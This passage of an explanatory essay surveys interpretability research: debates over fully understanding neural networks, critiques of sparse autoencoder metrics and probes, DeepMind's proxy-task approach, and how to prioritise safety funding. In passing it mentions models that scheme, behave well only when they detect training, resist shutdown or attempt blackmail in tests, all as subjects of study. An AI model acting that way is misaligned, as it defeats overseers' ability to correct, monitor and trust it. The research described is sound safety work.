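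Partial understanding is more promising for finding faults, but there are simpler alternatives. Oliver Habryka, who moderated the debate, suggested asking a model an innocent question related to escaping its developer's control and checking whether neurons associated with murder and deception became active. The reply was that a probe trained to detect murder and deception would work better, and a probe requires little understanding of the model.

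Sam Marks, commenting on the debate, described a problem that a probe might not solve. Suppose a model represents both "this is true" and "people believe this". If people believe every true statement in the training data, a probe cannot learn the difference. Rough knowledge of the model's structure could help. If one of two candidate features depends on other features involved in social reasoning, it probably tracks what people believe.

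Marks cited an experiment on an image classifier that relied on misleading clues. Researchers worked out roughly which components handled things like location and colour, and switched off those most likely to carry the misleading clues. The classifier then generalised as they wanted, although they had explained very little of how it worked. Greenblatt suspected that the task was easy enough for the classifier to still do it after such crude changes, and that a language model might have thousands of features that all look somewhat like truth.

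John Wentworth, another commenter, suggested that if a small set of variables almost completely determines a result, researchers can ignore the rest of the network when studying that result, even before they know how the variables produce it. He thought this would also need a precision of about 99%. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that interpretability researchers already look for such sets but cannot reach 99%, even for single pieces of behaviour, without including a large fraction of the network.

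Some goals lie between finding one fault and ruling out all of them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, arranged them in 2022 in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, named after the charts in strategy games that show which inventions lead to others. He classified the goals by whether a tool has to find some instances of a property or all of them, and by whether it examines a finished model, follows the model through training, or keeps working even when the developer trains against it. A goal is also harder if the model is trying to deceive.

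The Opus 4.6 audit met one of the easier goals by explaining particular behaviours in a trained model that did not seem to be hiding anything. The experiments that trained models against probes had a harder goal and mixed results. The hardest goal is a tool that finds every instance of what it is meant to detect in a deceptive model, and still works after the model is trained against it. Someone who accepts the threshold argument for that goal can still value the easier ones, which are useful in themselves and may lead to better methods.

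### Gao's case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original ambition of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He admits that this may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Gao was responding to researchers who had turned to more practical work. Nanda describes his own team's change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

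Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, the tool programmers use to inspect a program while it runs. A programmer without one can add commands that print a few values at a time, but each printout gives only a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger often reveals several false assumptions at once. He thinks a similar view of a model would help most when two hypotheses, such as that the model is scheming and that it isn't, predict the same behaviour.

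The comparison makes a persuasive case for looking inside models, but a weaker one for needing to understand them completely. Programmers use debuggers on programs they only partly understand. The attribution graph in the Opus 4.6 audit helped explain the misreported sum, even though it covered only a small part of the model.

Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. A developer who does not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working. Gao likens using such methods to fixing broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs. Understanding why a method works makes it more likely to carry over to new systems, or at least gives developers some warning before it fails. This is a stronger argument for deep understanding, because an audit that explains one odd behaviour in one model may teach researchers little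 about the next.

A common worry about full understanding is that nobody can tell whether research is getting closer to it. Gao answers with two kinds of measurement. One tests the quality of features. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use it to simulate the feature's activity, and put the simulated values into the model. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before.

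Researchers test whether a circuit is faithful by checking that it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. One strict method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out. Gao says the strictest measures researchers can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so they have to work with weaker ones. He sees this as room for measurable progress, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal. It also discourages researchers from adopting stricter tests, since their results may look no more impressive than before.

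Gao's main evidence of progress is work on sparse circuits at OpenAI. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 Small predicts who receives something in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in all, and it did not include the model's neurons. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day.

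Gao's team also used a slightly stricter test. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace everything outside it with average activations. If they average only over examples of the task, the averages still carry whatever those examples have in common, and the circuit gets that information without having to compute it. Gao's team averaged over all the training text instead.

However, the simpler circuits come from new models that the team trained to have few connections, so the comparison with GPT-2 Small is not like-for-like. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models. He acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. His next milestone is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

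One commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is a coherent goal. Models absorb much of the detail of the world, and no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question does not solve the problem, because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make the answer wrong. The commenter had once hoped for good approximate arguments that no such structure matters, but had become less optimistic because of how models behave in practice. For example, when researchers remove one component, others may compensate, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. The commenter also saw little reason to call the project ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable than today's.

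The same commenter liked most of the research Gao described, wanted it in the portfolio, and agreed with Gao that much of it was more likely to work on very different future systems. The objection is therefore to making full understanding the target. Another commenter argued that deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade than practical methods, and might let a developer correct a problem at its source.

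### What Cammarata measured

If individual neurons were readable, full understanding would seem more achievable. Researchers would also depend less on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose features may not be the variables the model uses.

In a comment on the 2023 debate, Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals by setting fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length. An SAE might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because these combinations of quantities are common in the data, even though the part of the network that draws does not use these categories. The features would be easy to label but would not explain how the network draws.

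Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can avoid this detour and study the neurons directly. He thinks they mistook a kind of generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training, for arbitrary mixing. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model. The model's neurons can take positive or negative values, and he assesses each side, or pole, separately. He estimates about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

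These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who looked only at the strongest activations would see one subject, but would see a looser group after including the weaker ones. Cammarata treats the score as a broad indication, not a precise measurement. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have multiple meanings.

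The 2023 figure of 1.7% of neurons understood is not comparable with the 90% figure from 2026, as Zvi also warns, because the 2026 audit changed the model, the tools, the unit of counting and the criterion. The 1.7% came from Cammarata's earlier project on GPT-2 XL, in which a language model wrote a description of each neuron and the researchers scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. A low score could mean that the neuron was confusing or that the AI tools of 2023 were poor.

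Cammarata's newer estimate of about 70% is for the same model as the earlier 1.7%, GPT-2 XL. Its sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the newer estimate used both better tools and a different criterion, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the neurons more strictly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, and it suggests that researchers can concentrate on the strongest activations. By the standard of the threshold argument, though, the effect may not be small. If the original loss were 2.0, the new loss would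 be about 2.06, which in the invented example above is equivalent to training with roughly a quarter of the compute.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations, which resembles the test of feature quality that Gao recommends. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, but 73% is well short of 99%, and errors could accumulate if researchers simulated many neurons at once. The paper also reports that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

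All of its figures on switching off weak activations come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026), a group outside Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If researchers failed to understand 3% of those 286,000, they would be missing more than 8,000 neurons on every token.

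### Readable parts and unreadable combinations

Nanda objects that a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with another. This objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could depend on hundreds of neurons at once. Most pairs probably do nothing interesting together, but a list of what each neuron means does not show which pairs do.

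The way neurons combine also explains why experts' estimates of progress can differ so much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. This could be true even if 90% of neurons have one main job, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how the network uses it.

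Cammarata expects understanding to compound, as in a crossword, where each answer narrows the possibilities for the next. Shone and Dunlap (2026) offer some support for this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less.

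Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This resembles the favourable case in the table above, where finding a single part can reveal the whole mechanism. But facts may be unusually easy to understand this way. The neurons used to recall a fact about Paris could all concern France or cities, while a plan to deceive might use neurons for ordinary things such as schedules and file permissions.

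In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work without first explaining the whole network. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in model organisms.

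Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped them see how. Given that result, a developer can stop relying on those methods, even though most of the network remains unexplained.

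## Measuring progress with tasks and baselines

Even if incomplete understanding can be useful, researchers need a way to tell whether a new method is more useful than the last one. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers cannot check an interpretability tool against the right answer and instead rely on metrics they can compute. These metrics can keep improving without the tools getting better at any task people want done. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented example.

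### What an SAE's training rewards

Let *â* be the sum of features that an SAE puts in place of an activation *a*, and *f₁* to *fₙ* the amounts of those features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard training loss, which in this notation is:

*loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes most of the amounts to zero. Suppose an SAE could reconstruct an activation using five features whose amounts total 3.0, with an error of 0.05, or using a single feature of amount 1.5, with an error of 0.15. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.35 and 0.30, so training favours the single feature. If λ is 0.01, they are 0.08 and 0.165, so training favours the five.

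Nothing in this formula refers to meaning. Researchers hoped that a sum with few terms would have to use the model's own concepts, but an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature. It would then reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, without explaining anything.

Feature absorption is a problem that occurs in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. But the penalty is lower if the "pig" feature covers both, so the "mammal" feature ends up active for every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. An auditor who relied on a deception feature with a similar gap would miss some deception, and could not detect the gap from a low loss.

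Between October 2023 and December 2024, researchers published several new SAE designs. One of them, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *K* largest feature activations. Most of the designs aimed to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features, and the newer ones did. But when Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, they found that reconstruction did not reliably predict performance on the others. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures. The oldest design was the worst at reconstruction, yet some versions of it did best when a probe could use only one feature.

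### Scores that random networks can match

Researchers also score how interpretable an SAE's features are by testing how well an AI-written label for each feature predicts which text will activate it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this score to SAEs built on language models with random parameters. These models had learned nothing, but in many settings their features scored about as well as those from trained models. The random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few, which makes them easy to label. In trained models, features became more complex in later layers, but the score did not reflect this. The score does measure something, since it fell to roughly chance level when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

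In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can explain most of the variation by recovering only common features, but the features that matter for safety may be rare.

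They then used real activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they held some parts at or near random values.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

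The results show that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. They don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the partly random SAEs could still learn something. In one version, each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, and the rest of the SAE trained normally.

Broader benchmarks have similar problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the measures in SAEBench and found that scores on two of them could fall as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Both assess whether switching off a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. Two of the Matryoshka design's five wins were on these measures, so part of the evidence for that design is now in doubt. The most reliable measure was a probing test with 113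 datasets, but even it separated variants of the same design poorly. Chanin also trained four variants three times each, and on several other measures a different variant won each round. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that some existing measures for image SAEs barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

### SAEs against ordinary probes

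A more direct approach is to pick a task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability and test whether SAEs help with it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test for the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised in unfamiliar ways.

They expected a probe that uses only a few SAE features to cope better than an ordinary probe with new kinds of prompt, because it should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

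The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They made others harmless by changing what the model had to do with the text, for example by asking how many words it contained. To test the probes on unfamiliar prompts, they used 3,850 examples drawn from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

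The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes that used about 20 features did nearly as well as the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This was partly because the SAEs had discarded useful information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. They also suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs may represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. The test was also limited because the ordinary probe already scored 0.999,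 which left the SAEs almost no room to beat it.

The SAEs did help in a way the researchers had not planned. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, so the ordinary probe also benefited from the discovery.

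Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including ordinary probes and small neural networks, on 113 datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball and whether a sentence was grammatical.

Their main test, which they call the quiver of arrows, measures what SAE probes add to existing methods. For each dataset, an imagined practitioner tries every available method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and measures its performance on separate test data. The researchers did this with and without SAE probes among the options. This procedure guards against the common mistake of trying many SAE probes, reporting the one with the best test result, and mistaking luck for progress.

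With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve average performance with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up 95% of the data. In two other conditions, the validation data would have misled the practitioner, so the researchers directly compared an SAE probe with an ordinary one. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage when they corrupted up to half of the training labels, and it often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

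In one of these failures, a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase. The label was accurate for the text the researchers had examined, but it suggested a more general concept than the feature represented.

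Another result shows how a weak baseline can make a tool look useful. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could combine evidence from the whole text but the baselines still read only the last token, the probes won on 19.6% of the datasets tested. That fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text too, so most of the apparent gain had come from reading more text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

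After these results and similar ones on steering and unlearning, DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues no longer expected that a little more work would make models easy to understand, though they did not call SAEs useless.

### Where SAEs have helped

The negative results have exceptions. Goodfire built a detector of personal data, such as names and addresses, for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The detector checks messages to Rakuten's AI agents by reading the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs alongside the agents. To protect privacy, Goodfire trained the detector on invented messages. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes generalized to real messages much better than probes on the raw activations, and Rakuten adopted the SAE probes.

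The advantage depended on the data and on the baseline. SAE probes did not beat ordinary probes on English-only data. The invented and real messages may have differed more from each other than the datasets in earlier studies did, and this detector had to classify each token instead of a whole prompt. Goodfire also reports an F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 96% for the SAE probe, compared with 51% for simply asking the same small model to find the personal data. But an even smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for probes over that model because a company can add new ones cheaply without disturbing those it already has.

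SAEs also did well in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which used them to match items across libraries of formal proofs written in different languages. They improved on raw activations by 0.03 to 0.30, depending on the pair of libraries. On computer code, however, they did worse than a string-comparison baseline in all seven programming languages tested.

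Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer an explanation for the mixed record. In most of the failures, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, and could train a probe for it directly if they had labelled examples. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. For example, to learn what makes people click on news headlines, researchers can train an SAE on the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks and label them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or using older methods of text analysis.

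As in audits, these hypotheses can be useful even if some are wrong, because researchers can check them without the SAE. But when a feature fails in a detector, the detector misses a case or raises a false alarm.

SAEs have also led to unexpected findings about models. Researchers studying hallucinations found features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. They had not needed to guess in advance that the model kept track of what it knew. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about things it did not know, or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

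Discoveries made with interpretability tools should also be compared with what simpler methods would find. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that separated human from AI-written text but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers could have learned this without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on a large text collection and looking at where it responded most strongly. SAEs were still convenient because labels for their features were already available, and they can separate several patterns that a single probe would mix.

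### From a safety goal to a test

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had concluded that it would have learned faster in 2024 if it had tested SAEs on practical tasks instead of trying to reduce their reconstruction error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the procedure the team now recommends.

A project starts from a safety goal, which the team calls its North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it. Success on a good proxy task would make them more confident of reaching the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, or using a probe or steering, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. The team calls this method minimalism and points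 out that the best steering direction in the Sonnet 4.5 tests came from one pair of contrasting prompts, not from an SAE.

One of the team's examples is a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Training data can contain a misleading cue that developers cannot realistically remove. For instance, a very capable model might notice signs that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. The safety goal was to control what a model learns from such data. In the proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data.

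For example, suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to choose the better of two answers to medical questions, and the better answer in the training data is always the longer one. A model that learns medicine and a model that learns to pick the longer answer will both score 100% in training. The developer can tell them apart with new questions where the better answer is shorter. The first model should do well on these, while the second will get nearly all of them wrong.

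Casademunt and Juang tried several methods that failed before they arrived at concept ablation, which removes an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning. If the concept corresponds to a direction *v* of length 1, they replace each activation *a* with:

*a − (a·v)v*

For example, if *a* is (5, 0, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then *a·v* is 3, and the new activation is (5, 0, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.2, −2.4, 1). Its product with *v* is zero, so none of the concept remains in that direction. In the medical example, *v* would represent the length of an answer. The model could no longer use this direction to choose the longer answer, so training would have to improve its choices in some other way, ideally by using medical knowledge. After training, the developer would stop removing the direction and give the model the new questions.

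The developer would also need baselines. If telling the model to ignore length worked just as well, there would be no reason to alter its activations. Removing a random direction would show whether the benefit came from removing the concept or just from disturbing the model. A test on ordinary medical questions would show whether the method had removed something useful along with the cue.

Casademunt and Juang also used concept ablation to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. This task is closer to the safety goal than the one about the length of medical answers. But the method still requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept and find its direction, and a future model might learn from a cue that nobody has noticed.

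For projects that start from curiosity instead of a task, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a time limit, which for DeepMind's own team is an ambitious two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task that could confirm what they have found. If they cannot find one, they should move on, though they may extend the time once.

A test to confirm an interpretability finding should measure something people can check without interpretability. Finding an SAE feature that affects the model and appears to represent evaluation awareness is weak evidence, because it relies on the feature's label. If steering with a direction made from prompts about evaluation changes how often the model attempts blackmail, that is stronger evidence, because anyone can count the attempts.

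Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin's project on reasoning models followed this pattern. They compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The base model could continue these sentences quite well, which suggested that it could already correct itself but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

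### Goodhart's law and curiosity

Proxy tasks are open to the same objection as reconstruction error, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches models writing things like "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, to test on different data, and to change the task when it no longer serves the goal.

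SAEBench shows why a fixed set of tasks is not enough. Two of its measures were unreliable as general scores, even though they came from a practical method for removing unwanted correlations from classifiers. Chanin found that both could fall during training.

Another objection is that a focus on performance crowds out understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories beforehand. The commenter also thought that deeper scientific work could show in advance whether a safety method would succeed, while practical fixes rely more on luck. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks that too many researchers already prefer this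 kind of work.

The team also points out that a task can test understanding itself. Researchers who think they know why a model resists shutdown can test their explanation by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the resistance. The team would also judge attempts at complete reverse engineering by their results on such tasks, whereas Gao measures how faithfully an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour.

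The history of SAEs partly supports both sides. Researchers spent a long time reducing reconstruction error without finding out what SAEs were good for. But if DeepMind's team had looked only at how well SAEs detected harmful requests, it would have missed that they were useful for finding faults in the data. A single proxy task can show that a tool is bad at one job, but it gives little information about jobs nobody has thought to test.

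Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a less structured way. According to DeepMind's team, Lindsey's team starts with an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and prompts until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. One project, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This gave them something to test, such as whether keeping the model far along this direction would help it resist jailbreaks without losing other abilities.

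For some questions, optimizing for a target during the research would distort the results. If Anthropic's researchers had searched for the steering direction that produced the most misconduct in Sonnet 4.5, they might have found one that simply made the model behave badly. They could adjust the steering to suppress the model's awareness of the test, but they could learn from the rate of misconduct only if they didn't use it to choose the steering.

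DeepMind's team regards Lindsey's team as unusually successful and gives two reasons why Lindsey's team can do without strict time limits. It is often among the first to examine a new leading model, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting, and it has good judgement about which leads to follow. Researchers with older models and less experience have more reason to set limits. Both approaches end with a test that does not depend on interpretability's own measures, and they differ mainly in how early researchers should choose that test.

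### Questions to ask about a partial result

- **Would a random version score as well?** SAEs built on untrained models often earned interpretability scores similar to those built on trained ones.
- **Does the gain survive a strong, simple baseline?** The SAE probes' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.
- **Does the method work on data unlike its training data?** The "living room" feature failed in French, while Rakuten's detector worked on real messages after training on invented ones.
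- **Can someone confirm the finding without the tool?** Researchers could check for question marks in the harmless requests by reading them.
- **Could the method pass the test and still fail at the safety goal?** A lie detector that only recognises open admissions could do this, and so could a method for removing misleading cues that works only on cues its developers already know about.

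## Deciding how much to invest in interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025 because it judged that they were not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. Funders, companies and students choosing a career have to make the same judgment about interpretability as a whole. Even if the field is valuable overall, another researcher or another million dollars could do more good elsewhere.

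### The value of one more researcher

Marginal value is the value of adding one more unit of something. In research it usually falls as a field grows, because the first researchers take the most promising problems. A common simplifying assumption is that each doubling of a field adds the same amount of value. Going from 10 researchers to 20 is then worth as much as going from 100 to 200, so an extra person in the larger field adds about a tenth as much as one in the smaller field.

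This is why people who set research priorities ask how neglected a problem is, meaning how little work others are putting into it. DeepMind's team, for example, thinks it is much easier to make a large difference by studying the internals of reasoning models, which few people have examined, than by working on SAEs. But neglect alone is not enough reason to work on a problem, since people may be ignoring it because nobody can solve it.

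The right choice also depends on who is choosing. A person has a comparative advantage in a kind of work if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose one researcher could finish four interpretability projects a year or four projects on AI control, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A colleague could finish one interpretability project or three control projects. The first researcher is better at both, but gives up only one control project for each interpretability project, while the colleague gives up three. If the field needs both kinds of work, the first researcher should work on interpretability.

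How much to invest also depends on access to models, because only a company's own staff, and any outsiders it lets in, can study the activations of an unreleased model. Nanda's team at DeepMind, however, studied shutdown resistance using only prompts and the model's written reasoning. He told Wiblin that anyone with a good open reasoning model could do that kind of research, so it did not have to be done at DeepMind.

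### Likely small gains and unlikely large ones

Someone who has decided to invest in interpretability still has to choose between projects. A standard way to compare them is by expected value, the chance of success multiplied by the benefit. For example, suppose two hypothetical projects cost the same. A modest one, perhaps a better probe for monitoring, has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points, for an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. An ambitious one, perhaps complete reverse engineering, has a 3% chance of cutting the risk by 50 points, for an expected value of 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 points.

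The ambitious project is worth slightly more than the modest one, but only if it finishes in time. If half of its successes would come after dangerous systems were in use, its value falls to 0.75. To match the modest project, it needs at least a 2.4% chance of success if every success would come in time, or a 3% chance if at least 80% would, and nobody can estimate the chance of a scientific breakthrough that precisely.

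| Change to the inputs | Modest project | Ambitious project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Half of the ambitious project's successes come too late | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| The ambitious project's chance is 1% | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| The ambitious project's chance is 10% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| The total risk is only 25% | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Half the time, someone else would have done the modest project anyway | 0.6 | 1.5 |

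The row about total risk matters because no project can cut a risk by 50 percentage points unless the risk is at least 50%. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the chances of AI doom stated by leaders of five large AI companies, which range from about 0% to 25%. At 25%, even a complete success could remove only 25 points. The modest project keeps its full value unless the risk is below 2%. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have more reason to back long shots, even if they agree with everyone else about the science.

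Funding one modest and one ambitious project can be worth more than funding two of the same kind. If a second modest project is worth 0.6, because the easiest gains came from the first, two modest projects are worth 1.8. Two ambitious projects that follow the same approach would mostly succeed or fail together, so together they are worth little more than 1.5. One of each is worth 2.7, or 1.95 if half of the ambitious successes come too late.

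A funder can do better still by reviewing the ambitious project early. Suppose it checks progress after spending a fifth of the budget. The project looks promising 30% of the time, including every case in which it would eventually succeed. Otherwise the funder stops it and spends the other four-fifths on modest work, worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The whole plan is worth 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.96, or about 2.2. With the penalty for lateness it is worth 1.4, still more than the modest project.

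This depends on the quality of the review. If it wrongly stopped a third of the projects that would have succeeded, the plan with the lateness penalty would be worth about 1.17, slightly less than the modest project. A review that every project passes adds nothing, so the funder needs a milestone that a failing project would miss. For complete reverse engineering, the milestone could be Gao's goal of a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, if the funder sets a date for it.

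### Where the people, papers and money go

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff. The ten that he classified under interpretability had 122, or about a fifth. Three organisations that evaluate models had 100, and the two classified under AI control had 11.

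These figures are rough, because the analysis gives each organisation only one label. All 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, although the company also has teams for control, evaluation and training. DeepMind's interpretability researchers fall under miscellaneous research. Readers of the analysis also pointed out that many people, especially in universities, work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Other guesses from 2025 are similar. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* put the number of full-time interpretability researchers worldwide at under 150, and Nanda spoke of a couple of hundred.

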